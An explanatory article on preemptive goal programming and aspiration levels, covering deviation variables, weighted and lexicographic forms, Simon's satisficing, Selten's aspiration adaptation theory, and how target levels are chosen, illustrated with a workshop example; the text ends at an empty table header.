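# Preemptive goal programming and aspiration levels: how ranked targets are set, solved, revised and gamed

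## What a goal program is and where it came from

Goal programming is a method from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and the use of scarce resources. It is used for decisions with conflicting objectives, such as raising a factory's profit while reducing its pollution. The decision maker, the person or body whose preferences the model should represent, sets a numerical target at which each objective counts as satisfied. A computer then looks for the plan that misses the targets by as little as possible. This approach reflects the idea of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting what is good enough. In preemptive, or lexicographic, goal programming, the decision maker also ranks the targets, and a lower-ranked target is used only to choose among the plans that do best on every higher-ranked one.

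### From a linear program to a goal

Goal programming builds on the linear program, which Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, describe as the most prominent type of mathematical optimisation problem. The unknowns are quantities to be chosen, such as how many units to make. The aim is to maximise or minimise a linear expression (each unknown times a fixed number, all added up) within limits set by linear inequalities. These inequalities define a region with flat sides, and if a best value exists, at least one corner of the region attains it. The classic simplex method moves from corner to corner. It can take extremely long on contrived problems, but it is usually fast in practice, and commercial software routinely solves very large linear programs.

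Suppose a workshop makes x1 units of one product and x2 units of another. Each unit takes one machine hour and there are 100 hours, so x1 + x2 ≤ 100. This is a hard constraint, meaning that no acceptable plan may break it. A unit of the first product earns 3 in profit and causes 2 in emissions; a unit of the second earns 2 and causes 1. If only profit mattered, the solution to the linear program would be to make 100 units of the first product and earn 300. Emissions would then be 200, and customers waiting for the second product would get nothing.

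The workshop's managers would instead like emissions of at most 120, profit of at least 260 and deliveries of the second product of at least 90. If they added all three as hard constraints, the profit and delivery targets would conflict. Devoting all 100 hours to the second product earns 200, and each hour moved to the first product adds 1, so a profit of 260 requires at least 60 units of the first product. Delivering 90 units of the second product leaves time for only 10 of the first. The software would report that the problem has no solution, which would do little to help the managers choose a plan.

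Goal programming gets round this by letting a plan miss a target and measuring the miss. For an objective f(x) with target level t, the modeller writes

f(x) + n − p = t, with n ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0.

A goal is an objective together with its target level. The deviation variable n is the shortfall below the target, and p is the excess above it. The equation doesn't rule out any plan, because n or p can absorb any gap. The choice of plan depends on the penalty, which applies only to unwanted deviations. For profit, the modeller penalises the shortfall n, because extra profit is welcome; for emissions, the excess p. If the target is an exact figure, such as a staffing level, the modeller penalises both.

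Written out in this way, the workshop's problem is as follows.

| Condition | Equation or inequality | Unwanted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine hours (hard constraint) | x1 + x2 ≤ 100 | none allowed |
| Emissions, at most 120 | 2x1 + x2 + n1 − p1 = 120 | p1 |
| Profit, at least 260 | 3x1 + 2x2 + n2 − p2 = 260 | n2 |
| Deliveries, at least 90 | x2 + n3 − p3 = 90 | n3 |

All the variables are zero or more.

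This definition does not fix n1 and p1 uniquely. Emissions of 125 should give n1 = 0 and p1 = 5, but n1 = 10 and p1 = 15 also fit the equation. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, explain why the modeller need not forbid this. Taking the same amount off both variables keeps the equation true and lowers the penalty, so at the optimum at least one of the two is zero. The pair therefore lets ordinary linear programming software handle the distance between a result and its target, which is an absolute value and so not linear.

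### Three ways to add up the misses

There are three standard ways to compare a plan that misses one target badly with a plan that misses several by a little, and the equations do not determine which to use.

Weighted goal programming minimises a weighted sum of all the unwanted deviations, here w1p1 + w2n2 + w3n3, so a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. The raw deviations can't be meaningfully added because they come in different units, such as money and emissions. Emmerich and Deutz therefore divide each deviation by its target level, which turns every miss into a fraction of the target and leaves the weights to express only importance.

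Another form, called minmax or Chebyshev goal programming, minimises the largest weighted deviation, which belongs to the worst-served goal. The name Chebyshev comes from a measure of distance that counts only the largest gap. This form also reduces to a linear program. The modeller adds one new variable, requires every weighted deviation to stay at or below it, and minimises that variable. Charnes and Cooper thought the form was a natural fit for problems involving fairness, and pointed to models for equal employment and for dividing state money among educational institutions.

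Preemptive goal programming sorts the goals into priority levels and minimises the unwanted deviations one level at a time, in order of rank. It ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In Charnes and Cooper's notation, each level has a factor M, and a higher level's factor is greater than any real multiple of a lower level's, so no gain at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one. Preemptive ranking can be combined with ordinary weights by placing several goals in the same level and weighting them within it.

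Three possible plans for the workshop, none of them proposed as the solution, show how much the choice matters. The percentages express each miss as a share of its target level, and all misses are weighted equally.

| Plan | x1, x2 | p1 (emissions) | n2 (profit) | n3 (deliveries) | Sum of misses | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| B | 25, 75 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 34.3% | 16.7% |
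| C | 0, 80 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 49.6% | 38.5% |

The order of the plans is A, B, C by the weighted sum and B, A, C by the largest miss. If the managers rank emissions first, profit second and deliveries third, the order becomes A, C, B. Plan B comes last because it overshoots the emissions target by 5 units, although it earns 65 more than C. This order is right only if the managers would give up any amount of profit to avoid those 5 units, and they commit themselves to that trade-off when they rank the goals this way.

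### Dominated and Pareto efficient solutions

Some solutions can be compared without weights or ranks. A solution is dominated if another available solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If every objective is written so that smaller is better, result y dominates result z when yi ≤ zi for every objective i and yi < zi for at least one. A solution that no other available solution dominates is called Pareto efficient, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

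Emmerich and Deutz illustrate this with four cars and a buyer who cares about price and top speed. A BMW costs 50,000 euros and reaches 210 km/h, while a Lincoln limousine costs 60,000 and reaches 130, so the BMW dominates the Lincoln. A Volkswagen Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h is cheaper but slower than the BMW, and a Ferrari at 100,000 euros and 232 km/h is faster but more expensive. None of these three dominates another. If the buyer also wants a long car, the Lincoln, at eight metres, joins the efficient set. Efficiency depends on the list of objectives, and adding an objective never removes a solution that was already efficient, provided no other solution had the same results.

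In the workshop, making 20 and 70 units gives emissions of 110, profit of 200 and deliveries of 70. Plan A has the same emissions but a profit of 210 and deliveries of 90, so it dominates. A goal program can still return the worse plan. If the managers had asked only for emissions of at most 120, profit of at least 190 and deliveries of at least 60, both plans would meet every target with zero unwanted deviations, and the model would rank them equally. This is a recognised weakness of goal programming, and *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems* (2025) still lists it as a potential issue.

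### From executive pay to public administration

The first published goal program dealt with executive salaries and involved neither ranked targets nor planning. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Robert Ferguson, of the consulting firm Methods Engineering Council, published it in 1955 in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*. They used linear programming to estimate parameters where least squares, the usual statistical technique, was difficult or impossible to apply. The targets were the figures to fit, and the deviations were the errors of fit. Twenty years later, Charnes and Cooper traced the method's ancestry at least to Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit astronomer who tried to draw lines through astronomical observations around 1750.

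In a casual, rather funny 1975 account of the method's early years, they proposed a "10-year rule". The method originated around 1952, was named some ten years later in an appendix to their 1961 textbook on linear programming in management, and took almost another ten to find wide use. They wrote that they had meant it as a "work horse", in contrast to a thoroughbred that only specially trained riders can manage.

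Others developed much of what is now the standard method. Yuji Ijiri, an accounting scholar, developed the mathematics of preemptive priorities in 1965. James Ignizio, an engineer, had already used goal programming in the early 1960s to place antennas on the second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. Textbooks by Sang Lee in 1972 and Ignizio in 1976 brought the method to a much wider audience, and Ignizio's explained how to solve a ranked problem as a series of ordinary linear programs.

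Charnes and Cooper attributed the surge in applications after 1971 mainly to government. Private firms had been the first civilian users, but working with several goals at once suited public bodies, which rarely have a single figure such as profit to maximise. Charnes and Cooper's examples include budgets for public health and drug control, and a US Coast Guard programme against oil spills. The Coast Guard model was used to choose what share of oil transfers between ship and shore to monitor. Its target was a range from 20% to 40%, within which the penalty stayed constant. The penalty curve was based partly on the assumed link between monitoring and spills, and partly, as was openly stated, on the judgments and preferences of the programme's management.

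A shortened problem from the US Navy's civilian personnel office shows the arithmetic. The targets were 30 staff of one type and 200 of another in the first period, then 70 and 300 in the second. Each post of the first type used 15 units of a shared resource, and each post of the second type used 13. The resource was limited to 3,000 units in the first period and 4,000 in the second, and the second period also required at least 44 staff of the first type and 143 of the second. The optimum was about 27 and 200 staff in the first period and 44 and about 257 in the second, meeting only one of the four targets. Every missing post carried the same penalty, so the shortfall fell first on the type that used more of the resource. Weighting the gaps equally was therefore a choice about priorities, even though nobody had decided that those staff mattered less.

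### How widely the ranked form has spread

Research on goal programming as a whole has continued since Schniederjans (1995), in *The Life Cycle of Goal Programming Research as Recorded in Journal Articles*, concluded that output had followed a life cycle and was in decline. Colapinto, Jayaraman and Marsiglio (2015), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis with goal programming in engineering, management and social sciences*, reported renewed interest, with marked growth in engineering since 2010. Jones and Tamiz (2016), in *A Review of Goal Programming*, described a fast-developing field with new variants and combinations. In finance, a 2023 Scopus search found 155 relevant articles from 1973 to 2022, 109 of them from the last two decades of that period.

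The ranked form's share of this is harder to determine and differs by field. Colapinto and colleagues' table of engineering applications lists three papers under lexicographic goal programming and 36 under fuzzy goal programming, which replaces sharp targets with degrees of satisfaction. Three is probably an undercount, because at least one paper in the table's largest category, "other variants", uses a ranked model to choose suppliers, according to the review's text. Ranked and weighted models are better established in management science, economics and social science. Lee introduced the ranked form to portfolio selection in 1972, with goals for dividends and earnings growth. It was common there until the 1980s, and more recent work has concentrated on fuzzy, probabilistic and polynomial versions.

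## Simon's rule of accepting what is good enough

Herbert Simon published the first formal model of a satisfactory result in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), a year before he began to use the word satisficing. He argued against the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows every option and its consequences, has complete and stable preferences, and can work out which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a procedure that someone with limited information and computing power could follow.

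### Satisfactory or unsatisfactory

The model has a set A of possible actions, a set S of possible outcomes, and a payoff V(s), the value the chooser puts on outcome s. An action a may lead to any outcome in a subset Sa of S. In standard theories, the chooser compares all the actions using the payoffs of all their possible outcomes. A cautious chooser compares the worst payoff of each action, and one who knows the probabilities compares the average payoffs.

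Simon reduced the payoff to two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. Someone selling a house might regard any price from $15,000 up as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The choice then takes two steps:

1. Find a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Find an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S′, so that Sa ⊆ S′.

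If every possible outcome of an action is satisfactory, the chooser can accept it without knowing any probabilities. This test is strict, because a single unsatisfactory possible outcome, however unlikely, rules an action out.

At first the chooser may have only a vague idea of where each action leads, and finding out takes effort. A two-valued payoff, which classes outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, reduces that effort because the chooser needs to investigate only actions that look likely to end in S′, the set of satisfactory outcomes. Simon used chess as an example. From a position in the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of eight moves by each player. Simon tried his procedure on two such positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won game whatever the opponent replied, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

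One objection to Simon's rule is that it counts prices of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any seller would prefer the second. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will follow. He also said that extra money above the aspiration level may matter so little to some people that two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, are a fair approximation. Neither reply helps a seller who holds both offers at once and cares about the difference. A goal program has the same problem when two plans meet every target but one is better on every goal.

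### Several standards and no ranking

Many choices involve values with no common unit. Simon mentioned a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. He gave each value its own payoff Vi and its own aspiration level ki, and called an outcome satisfactory only if

Vi(s) ≥ ki for every i.

The two steps stay the same. The chooser never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. The payoffs can also belong to different people, in which case an outcome is satisfactory only if it is acceptable to every member of the group.

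Simon pointed out the connection with linear programming. Checking whether a plan satisfies a list of inequalities is a different task from finding the best plan, and a minimum payoff adds one more inequality to the list. Unlike goal programming, Simon's rule doesn't measure how far an option falls short, so a job that falls a dollar short on salary fails in the same way as one that falls short on everything.

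Simon's 1955 model does not rank the aspiration levels either, so nothing in it determines which should give way if they conflict. In 1962, three years before Ijiri's work on ranked goals, the German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten included an order of urgency in their theory of how people and firms choose.

### When search goes badly or well

Under the rule as it stands, there may be no satisfactory action or dozens of them. When options come up one at a time, the chooser can take the first satisfactory one, but the choice then depends on the order of search. Simon then described two adjustments that people make over a series of choices.

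One way to arrive at a single satisfactory option is to lower the aspiration level when such options are hard to find and raise it when they are easy to find. Suppose five options are worth 40, 55, 62, 70 and 81 to the chooser. At a level of 90 none passes, but if the level drops to 80, one does. At a level of 50 four pass, and raising the level by tens eventually leaves only the option worth 81. Lowering the level therefore ensures that some option eventually passes, while raising it reduces the number that do. Large steps can still leave several options, since a drop from 90 straight to 60 lets in three. Simon gave no rule for choosing which level to lower when there are several payoffs.

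The other adjustment is to change the set of options being considered, which is usually smaller than the set of all possible options. The set widens when search goes badly and narrows when it goes well. The workshop's managers could lower their delivery target, or keep it and look into overtime or a second machine. Simon called a chooser more persistent the more it widened the set instead of lowering its standards. He had some informal evidence that people do look for new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one action could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were reluctant to stick to the actions allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

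### What the best asking price requires

In an appendix, Simon asked how a rational seller would set the aspiration level. Each day the seller of a house fixes an acceptance price, takes the highest offer above it, and waits for the next day if there is none. If the house must be sold by a certain date, the seller can work backwards from that date to find the best acceptance price for each day. It equals the price the seller can expect to get by waiting, because accepting less or refusing more would lower the expected sale price.

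Suppose a seller receives one offer a day, every amount between $100,000 and $200,000 is equally likely, and the seller must accept the offer that comes on the last day. The last offer will average $150,000, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything above that. Half of all offers are above $150,000, and they average $175,000. Before the second-to-last offer arrives, the expected sale price is therefore 0.5 × $175,000 + 0.5 × $150,000 = $162,500, so two days before the last day, the seller should accept anything above $162,500.

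| Day | Best acceptance price | Chance of a sale | Average accepted offer | Expected sale price from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | any offer | 100% | 150 | 150 |
| One day before | 150 | 50% | 175 | 162.5 |
| Two days before | 162.5 | 37.5% | 181.3 | 169.5 |
| Three days before | 169.5 | 30.5% | 184.8 | 174.2 |

The seller sets an aspiration level and takes the first offer that meets it, as in satisficing. But the best level depends on the range of the offers, how likely each amount is, how often offers arrive and how many days remain. If offers ran from 100 to 300, the acceptance price would be 200 on the day before the last, 225 the day before that and about 239 a day earlier. Satisficing was supposed to make knowledge of future offers unnecessary. As Simon noted, a seller who already has an acceptance price need only compare it with each offer, but computing the best price requires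 "virtually complete information" about all the offers still to come.

Simon proposed giving up the calculation. A seller without the information assumes a price at which the house will certainly sell in the end, starts with a fairly high acceptance price, watches the offers, and moves the acceptance price up or down until an offer is good enough. Simon called this a "more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought people could manage it in a wide range of practical situations.

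A seller can lose very little by setting aspiration levels imprecisely, provided they fall in roughly the right range. With four days to sell, a seller who holds out for at least 180, then 170, then 160, and takes any offer on the last day, gets 173.1 on average, against 174.2 for the best possible levels. Holding out for 160 on each of the first three days gives 173.5. A seller who misjudges the market and holds out for 250, then 225, then 200 never sells before the last day and averages 150, the same as someone who takes the first offer.

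Used-car dealers seem to set prices in much this way. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe an earlier study by two of them of the online used-car market. Nearly all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers in areas with more people and more competitors waited less time before each cut, which suggests that they had fitted the rule to local conditions. The rule also explains why two nearly identical cars on one lot can have different prices, because one has been there longer.

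### Is it optimising in disguise?

Many economists have taken the house example as a reason to doubt that satisficing is a separate idea. Searching takes time and money, and once the payoff accounts for both, a person who stops at a good enough option may be maximising. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace this objection to the economist George Stigler's 1961 work on search. Optimal search theory gives the objection some support, because its solutions often take the form of an aspiration level. In the secretary problem, an employer sees applicants in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best one. The employer's best policy is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of them.

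Simon wrote that if payoffs and search costs could both be measured in money, one could work out an optimal degree of persistence. But in general the chooser doesn't know those costs and has no weights for combining several payoffs. Trying to optimize the search also leads to a regress, which Artinger and colleagues credit to the economist John Conlisk. If thinking takes effort, then working out how much to think also takes effort, and so does working out how much effort to spend on that. At some point the chooser has to stop without having shown that stopping is optimal.

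I think Simon's side better describes how people decide, because an observer who knows all the costs can call a stopping point optimal even if the chooser calculated nothing. But the two accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, since in both, people stop at a threshold. To separate them, we would need a case where the best threshold should move in a known way but people's thresholds don't move with it.

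### Thresholds in the laboratory

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, ran an experiment that allows such a test. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 money prizes. Each prize was written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so that finding its value took effort. In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best prize 38% of the time, and the prizes they chose were worth an average of $3.12 less per round than the best available.

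To observe the search itself, the experimenters paid another 76 students differently. These students could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. They were paid for whatever they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards, so it was in their interest to always keep the best prize found so far selected. Their switches were consistent with a one-by-one search. Nearly 70% of the students moved to an equal or higher prize in more than nine out of ten switches. The experimenters classed 68 of the 76 as sequential searchers and used their choices to estimate the value at which people stopped looking in each type of list.

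| Prizes in the list | Operations per prize | Estimated stopping level | Rounds in which the best prize was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% |

A fixed stopping level accounted for about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for guessing. A fixed time limit did not fit these decisions. Students who found a high prize early stopped quickly, and those who kept switching took much longer.

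In the version with the random payment moment, later search is less and less likely to affect the payment, so an optimiser's stopping level should fall during the round. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students' level fell. In their model of optimal search, the best level also doesn't depend on the length of the list, but the students set higher levels for longer lists, perhaps because they expected a better prize. They did set lower levels for the harder sums, as an optimiser would when search takes more effort. This looks like a rule of thumb that people adjust to their surroundings without working out the best adjustment.

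The estimates rest on the simplifying assumption that everyone facing the same type of list has the same underlying level, with random variation around it. Their fit was also judged on the same choices used to produce them. Other evidence is more mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing.

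Money prizes also can't test the version of Simon's rule with several standards, because they differ in only one respect. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, came closer to testing it by tracking shoppers' eyes as they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. According to Artinger and colleagues, a model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted the choices much better than one in which shoppers added the attributes up into a single utility. However, after finding a packet that met all their levels, the shoppers spent some time gathering more information before they settled on it.

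### Where good enough does well

Artinger and colleagues conclude that how well satisficing works depends on what the chooser can know. Under what they call risk, the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. If the calculation is also feasible and no search is needed, satisficing can at best equal optimisation and will often do worse. A simple rule can beat an elaborate one under uncertainty, when the chooser can't list everything that might happen. It can also do so when the list is complete but too long for any person or machine to find the best entry, as in chess. The reviewers don't think either kind of rule is better in general.

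Their explanation comes from statistics. When a rule has to be fitted to a limited sample of past cases, its expected squared error in predicting new ones is

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a rule's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and noise is whatever no rule could predict. Elaborate rules have many quantities to estimate, which tends to lower the bias and raise the variance. A simple rule may be somewhat wrong on average but vary less between samples, and with little data it can be more accurate overall.

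In one of the reviewers' many examples, shops often predict which customers will buy again by checking only whether the last purchase falls within a set number of days. Across 60 data sets from many fields, this kind of rule predicted future events better than methods that used far more information, including random forests, a machine-learning technique that combines many decision trees. In a separate comparison on 63 data sets, simple rules did well when data were scarce but lost their advantage as the samples grew.

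I would be careful about applying this to someone choosing among their own goals. Most of these tests are about prediction, which can be scored against a right answer, and the reviewers say they used such problems for convenience. They also define satisficing broadly. One rule they include compares two options on the most informative attribute and decides if they differ at all, which they describe as an aspiration level of zero. That is very different from setting a standard for profit or emissions. They also say that few models of satisficing under uncertainty specify how people form or adjust their aspiration levels.

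### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

Selten explained his and Sauermann's 1962 theory in the lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011). A firm pursues several goal variables, such as profit and market share, and has no overall utility that would let it trade one for another. Each variable has a scale of separate levels, so the possible combinations form a grid. The firm doesn't know in advance which combinations are feasible, but it can find out one at a time.

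Starting from a feasible combination, the firm tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is not feasible, it tries the next most urgent. When no goal can be raised, the firm stops and carries out the plan. If the starting combination is not feasible, the firm lowers a designated retreat variable step by step until the combination is feasible, then tries to raise its goals again.

The workshop illustrates this if we ignore emissions and change targets in steps of 10. With 100 machine hours, delivering D units of the second product allows a profit of at most 300 − D. Suppose the managers start from a profit of 220 and deliveries of 60. If profit is more urgent, they raise it to 230 and then to 240, the most they can earn with 60 deliveries. If deliveries are more urgent, they keep profit at 220 and raise deliveries to 80. Their original targets of 260 and 90 cannot both be met.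 If they start there and lower the delivery target, they end at 260 and 40. If they lower the profit target instead, they end at 210 and 90, which is plan A from the earlier comparison. None of these end points is better than another on both goals, and the managers never ask which they would prefer overall.

Selten's theory is close to preemptive goal programming, but its ranking only determines which aspiration level to move next, and the ranking can change as the levels change. A firm might put profit first until it reached 230 and market share first after that. The firm's final levels therefore depend on where it started, which is not true of a ranked goal program with fixed targets.

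Selten argued against utility partly on computational grounds. Checking whether a large set of preferences or probability judgements is consistent is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. He concluded that people can't be the consistent decision makers of standard theory. That seems right for perfect consistency, but people could still be roughly consistent most of the time.

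Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012) also tested the theory in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, in which 63 participants each ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Participants knew which quantities affected which others and where there were delays, but had no figures for these effects. They chose their own goal variables and aspiration levels, and the computer showed whether the levels were feasible and whether they could be improved. Selten reported that participants settled on more than one goal in 92% of periods. As the theory predicts, they tended to raise exactly one level when there was room for improvement, to lower exactly one when the combination was infeasible, and to move on to the next period when neither applied. One participant earned over 94% of the profit that full optimisation with the exact equations would have produced.

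Participants who kept their goals for longer, and whose goals matched what actually drove profit in the simulation, tended to earn more, but this correlation may only reflect a better understanding of the market. The software also required participants to set aspiration levels, so the experiment is better evidence of how people adjust their levels than of whether they would set any unprompted. In a second experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. A comparison group made the investment decisions directly, without stating any goals, and took on more and more risk as the quiet periods went by, even though those periods had taught them nothing about crises. Risk stayed more level among participants who had to set goals.

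Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (2009), looked for the same habits in computer programs that students wrote to solve two problems. In one, 57 students wrote programs to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product. Three judges found elements of Selten's theory in about 77% of the programs on average. This figure is generous because it includes programs that searched for a good value for either price or quality and set the other by a ready-made formula. Rosenfeld and Kraus marked these as trivial cases, and without them the share is about 39%. The programs' average profit was roughly a third below the optimum.

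The other problem was to buy a television as cheaply as possible when each shop visit cost 15 and prices varied around an average of 1,000. The best policy is to keep a fixed aspiration level and search until a shop offers a price of 789 or less. None of the 41 students found it. About 30 of them chose a price they would accept at once but also a maximum number of shops, after which they would settle for the cheapest price seen. This is the falling aspiration level Simon described, and it was a mistake in this problem because the chance of finding a low price was the same at every shop. The mistake cost little, however. Students told to write the best program they could paid 828 on average, including the cost of the visits, compared with 789 under the optimal policy.

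## Writing the goals and choosing the target levels

Unlike the house seller and Selten's firm, who find their standards as they go along, a goal programmer has to write the standards down before running the model. For each item on the managers' list, someone must decide whether it is a hard constraint or a goal, which misses matter, what number to aim for and how to measure a miss.

### Constraint or goal

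Bottoms and Bartlett (1975), in *Resource Allocation through Goal Programming*, modelled about 9,050 acres of the Colorado State Forest, with targets for cattle, camping, timber, wildlife, soil loss and profit. In one run they made the budget of $45,250 a hard constraint and ranked camping first. The best plan provided 38,613 visitor days against a target of 45,000, and a profit of $434,500 against a target of $2 million. In another run they kept the same order but made the budget the lowest-ranked goal instead of a constraint. The resulting plan met both targets and cost $1,391,089, about 31 times the budget.

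Nobody could carry out the second plan if the state had fixed the budget. But if the foresters could ask for more money, they could see from the plan roughly what their other targets would cost.

The opposite mistake is to treat a preference as a hard constraint, which hides what the preference costs in profit. If the workshop's managers forbid emissions above 120, their maximum profit is 220, from 20 units of the first product and 80 of the second. Each extra unit of emissions allowed would add 1 to profit, so a ceiling of 125 would allow a profit of 225.

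One rough test is to ask the decision makers what they would do with a plan that broke the limit by one unit. The limit is a constraint if they would reject the plan, and a goal if they would ask what they got in return. Even the 100 machine hours might be a goal if the workshop can pay for overtime.

If the target of a top-priority goal is attainable, it restricts the choice of plan exactly as a hard constraint would. If not, the software returns the plan that comes closest to it instead of reporting that no solution exists. This is convenient for a budget but risky for a legal limit. The software will label a plan optimal even if it breaks the law, so someone has to check the deviation from the target.

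### Which misses count

The next choice is whether to penalise falling short of a target, exceeding it, or both. Modellers can easily penalise both out of habit. If the workshop did this with its target of 90 deliveries, a plan with 100 deliveries would be penalised as much as one with 80.

Penalising only shortfalls can also allow an unwanted excess. The forest plan that broke the budget also produced 7.76 million board feet of spruce and fir, against a target of 120,000. At the 7,000 board feet an acre that Bottoms and Bartlett assumed for clear-cutting, this would mean felling about 1,100 of the area's 1,450 acres of spruce and fir. Timber above the target carried no penalty and helped to meet the profit target. Foresters who would object to felling on that scale need a second goal with an upper limit.

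### Where the numbers come from

Targets taken from laws and technical standards are easy to defend. The U.S. Coast Guard planned for at least 95% compliance with federal fisheries rules in the 1999 fiscal year. But its stated aim was healthier fish stocks, and compliance helps the fish only if the rules are good. The observed rate also depends on which boats the inspectors choose to board. Technical standards can also be stricter than the decision requires. *Combination of linear and weighted goal programming with penalty function*, which describes a tool for planning dairy cows' feed, treats nutrient standards as goals and allows small, harmless deviations from them. In tests on cows giving 25 kg of milk a day, this produced rations that were better in both cost and nutrition than the usual least-cost ones. Doctors who plan radiotherapy also start from published dose limits.

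An organisation can base targets on its past performance, but that record does not show what it could achieve. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Marine Environmental Protection Program* (1975) based its performance standards on an analysis of oil pollution statistics. More than twenty years later, the Coast Guard aimed to cut spills by 20% from a 1993 baseline of 7.04 gallons per million gallons shipped, which it took from a curve fitted to several years of data. It gave the target as 5.04 gallons, a cut of 28%. A 20% cut would be 5.63 gallons, so an office could achieve the stated percentage cut without reaching the target in gallons.

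The records may also be poor. In the same plan, the U.S. Coast Guard dropped an earlier measure, the share of spilled oil removed, after four years of trying to use it. The data tended to understate the size of spills and overstate how much oil crews removed.

Targets also go out of date when resources change. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Multi-Objective Programming*, point out that an income target is easier to reach with more land, labour or equipment. A second machine would double the workshop's hours and raise its maximum profit from 300 to 600. The target of 260 would then be less than half of what the workshop could earn.

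Comparison with others avoids some of this, provided the others face similar conditions. But combining the best figures from different workshops can produce targets that are impossible to meet together. Suppose one similar workshop makes 70 units of the first product and 30 of the second, for a profit of 270 and emissions of 170. Another makes 10 and 90, for a profit of 210 and emissions of 110. A manager who copies the higher profit and the lower emissions sets targets of 270 and 110. With 100 machine hours, no plan could meet both, because emissions of 110 allow a profit of at most 210.

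Data envelopment analysis avoids mixing records in this way. It compares each unit, such as a hospital or a university, with weighted combinations of real units. A score of 0.8 means that some combination delivers at least as much using 80% of the unit's resources. Lozano and Contreras (2022), in *Centralised resource allocation using Lexicographic Goal Programming*, combined this kind of comparison with three ranked priority levels to allocate resources and set targets across Spain's public universities. But the scores depend on the group, so if every university in it wastes money, the least wasteful one looks fully efficient.

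Perhaps most often, managers and experts simply name a target figure. But decision makers sometimes can't state their targets precisely (Anvary Rostamy and Tabata, 1998, *Appraising the Effectiveness of GP in Incorporating the Decision Maker(DM)'s Preferences*), and members of a group may disagree about them (Lewis, 2011, *Using DEA Factor Efficiency Scores to Eliminate Subjectivity in Goal Programming*). People who will be judged against a target also have a reason to ask for an easy one.

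Lewis dealt with this by not using targets. When he and his colleagues studied outpatient surgery centres, they thought managers would find it extremely difficult to set targets for income and complications. They used data envelopment analysis to score each procedure and favoured those that scored well on both goals. Managers no longer have to guess at targets, but the method is still subjective because the analyst chooses the formula that balances the two goals, and a manager might want to put avoiding complications first.

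### Optimising each objective alone

A modeller can also calculate what is possible before anyone sets a target. Anvary Rostamy and Tabata recommend finding the minimum and maximum of each objective separately, within the hard constraints. The best results for the workshop are as follows.

| Objective optimised alone | Units made | Profit | Emissions | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 100 and 0 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
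| Lowest emissions | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most deliveries | 0 and 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The managers can see from this table that a profit target of 260 is 87% of the maximum, and that emissions are lowest when the workshop is closed. The table doesn't show whether targets can be met together. Profit of 260, emissions of 120 and 90 deliveries are each well within its limits, but no plan meets both the profit and emissions targets.

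Some software turns these results into targets automatically. FICO's *Goal Programming*, the manual for a commercial solver, describes a preemptive option that sets each target at the objective's own best value, less a percentage or a fixed amount. With a 10% allowance, the workshop's targets would be a profit of 270, 90 deliveries and zero emissions. Emissions would need a fixed allowance instead, because 10% of zero is zero. The dairy feed tool applies the same idea to cost only. It finds the cheapest ration by ordinary linear programming and uses that cost as the target in the goal program.

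A target calculated like this is based on the workshop's machines rather than on what would satisfy the managers, so it is probably most useful as a check on targets from other sources.

### Too low or out of reach

The workshop's first priority is profit, its second is to keep emissions to at most 120, and its third is to make 90 deliveries. The next table shows what happens when only the profit target changes.

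| Profit target | Profit | Emissions | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
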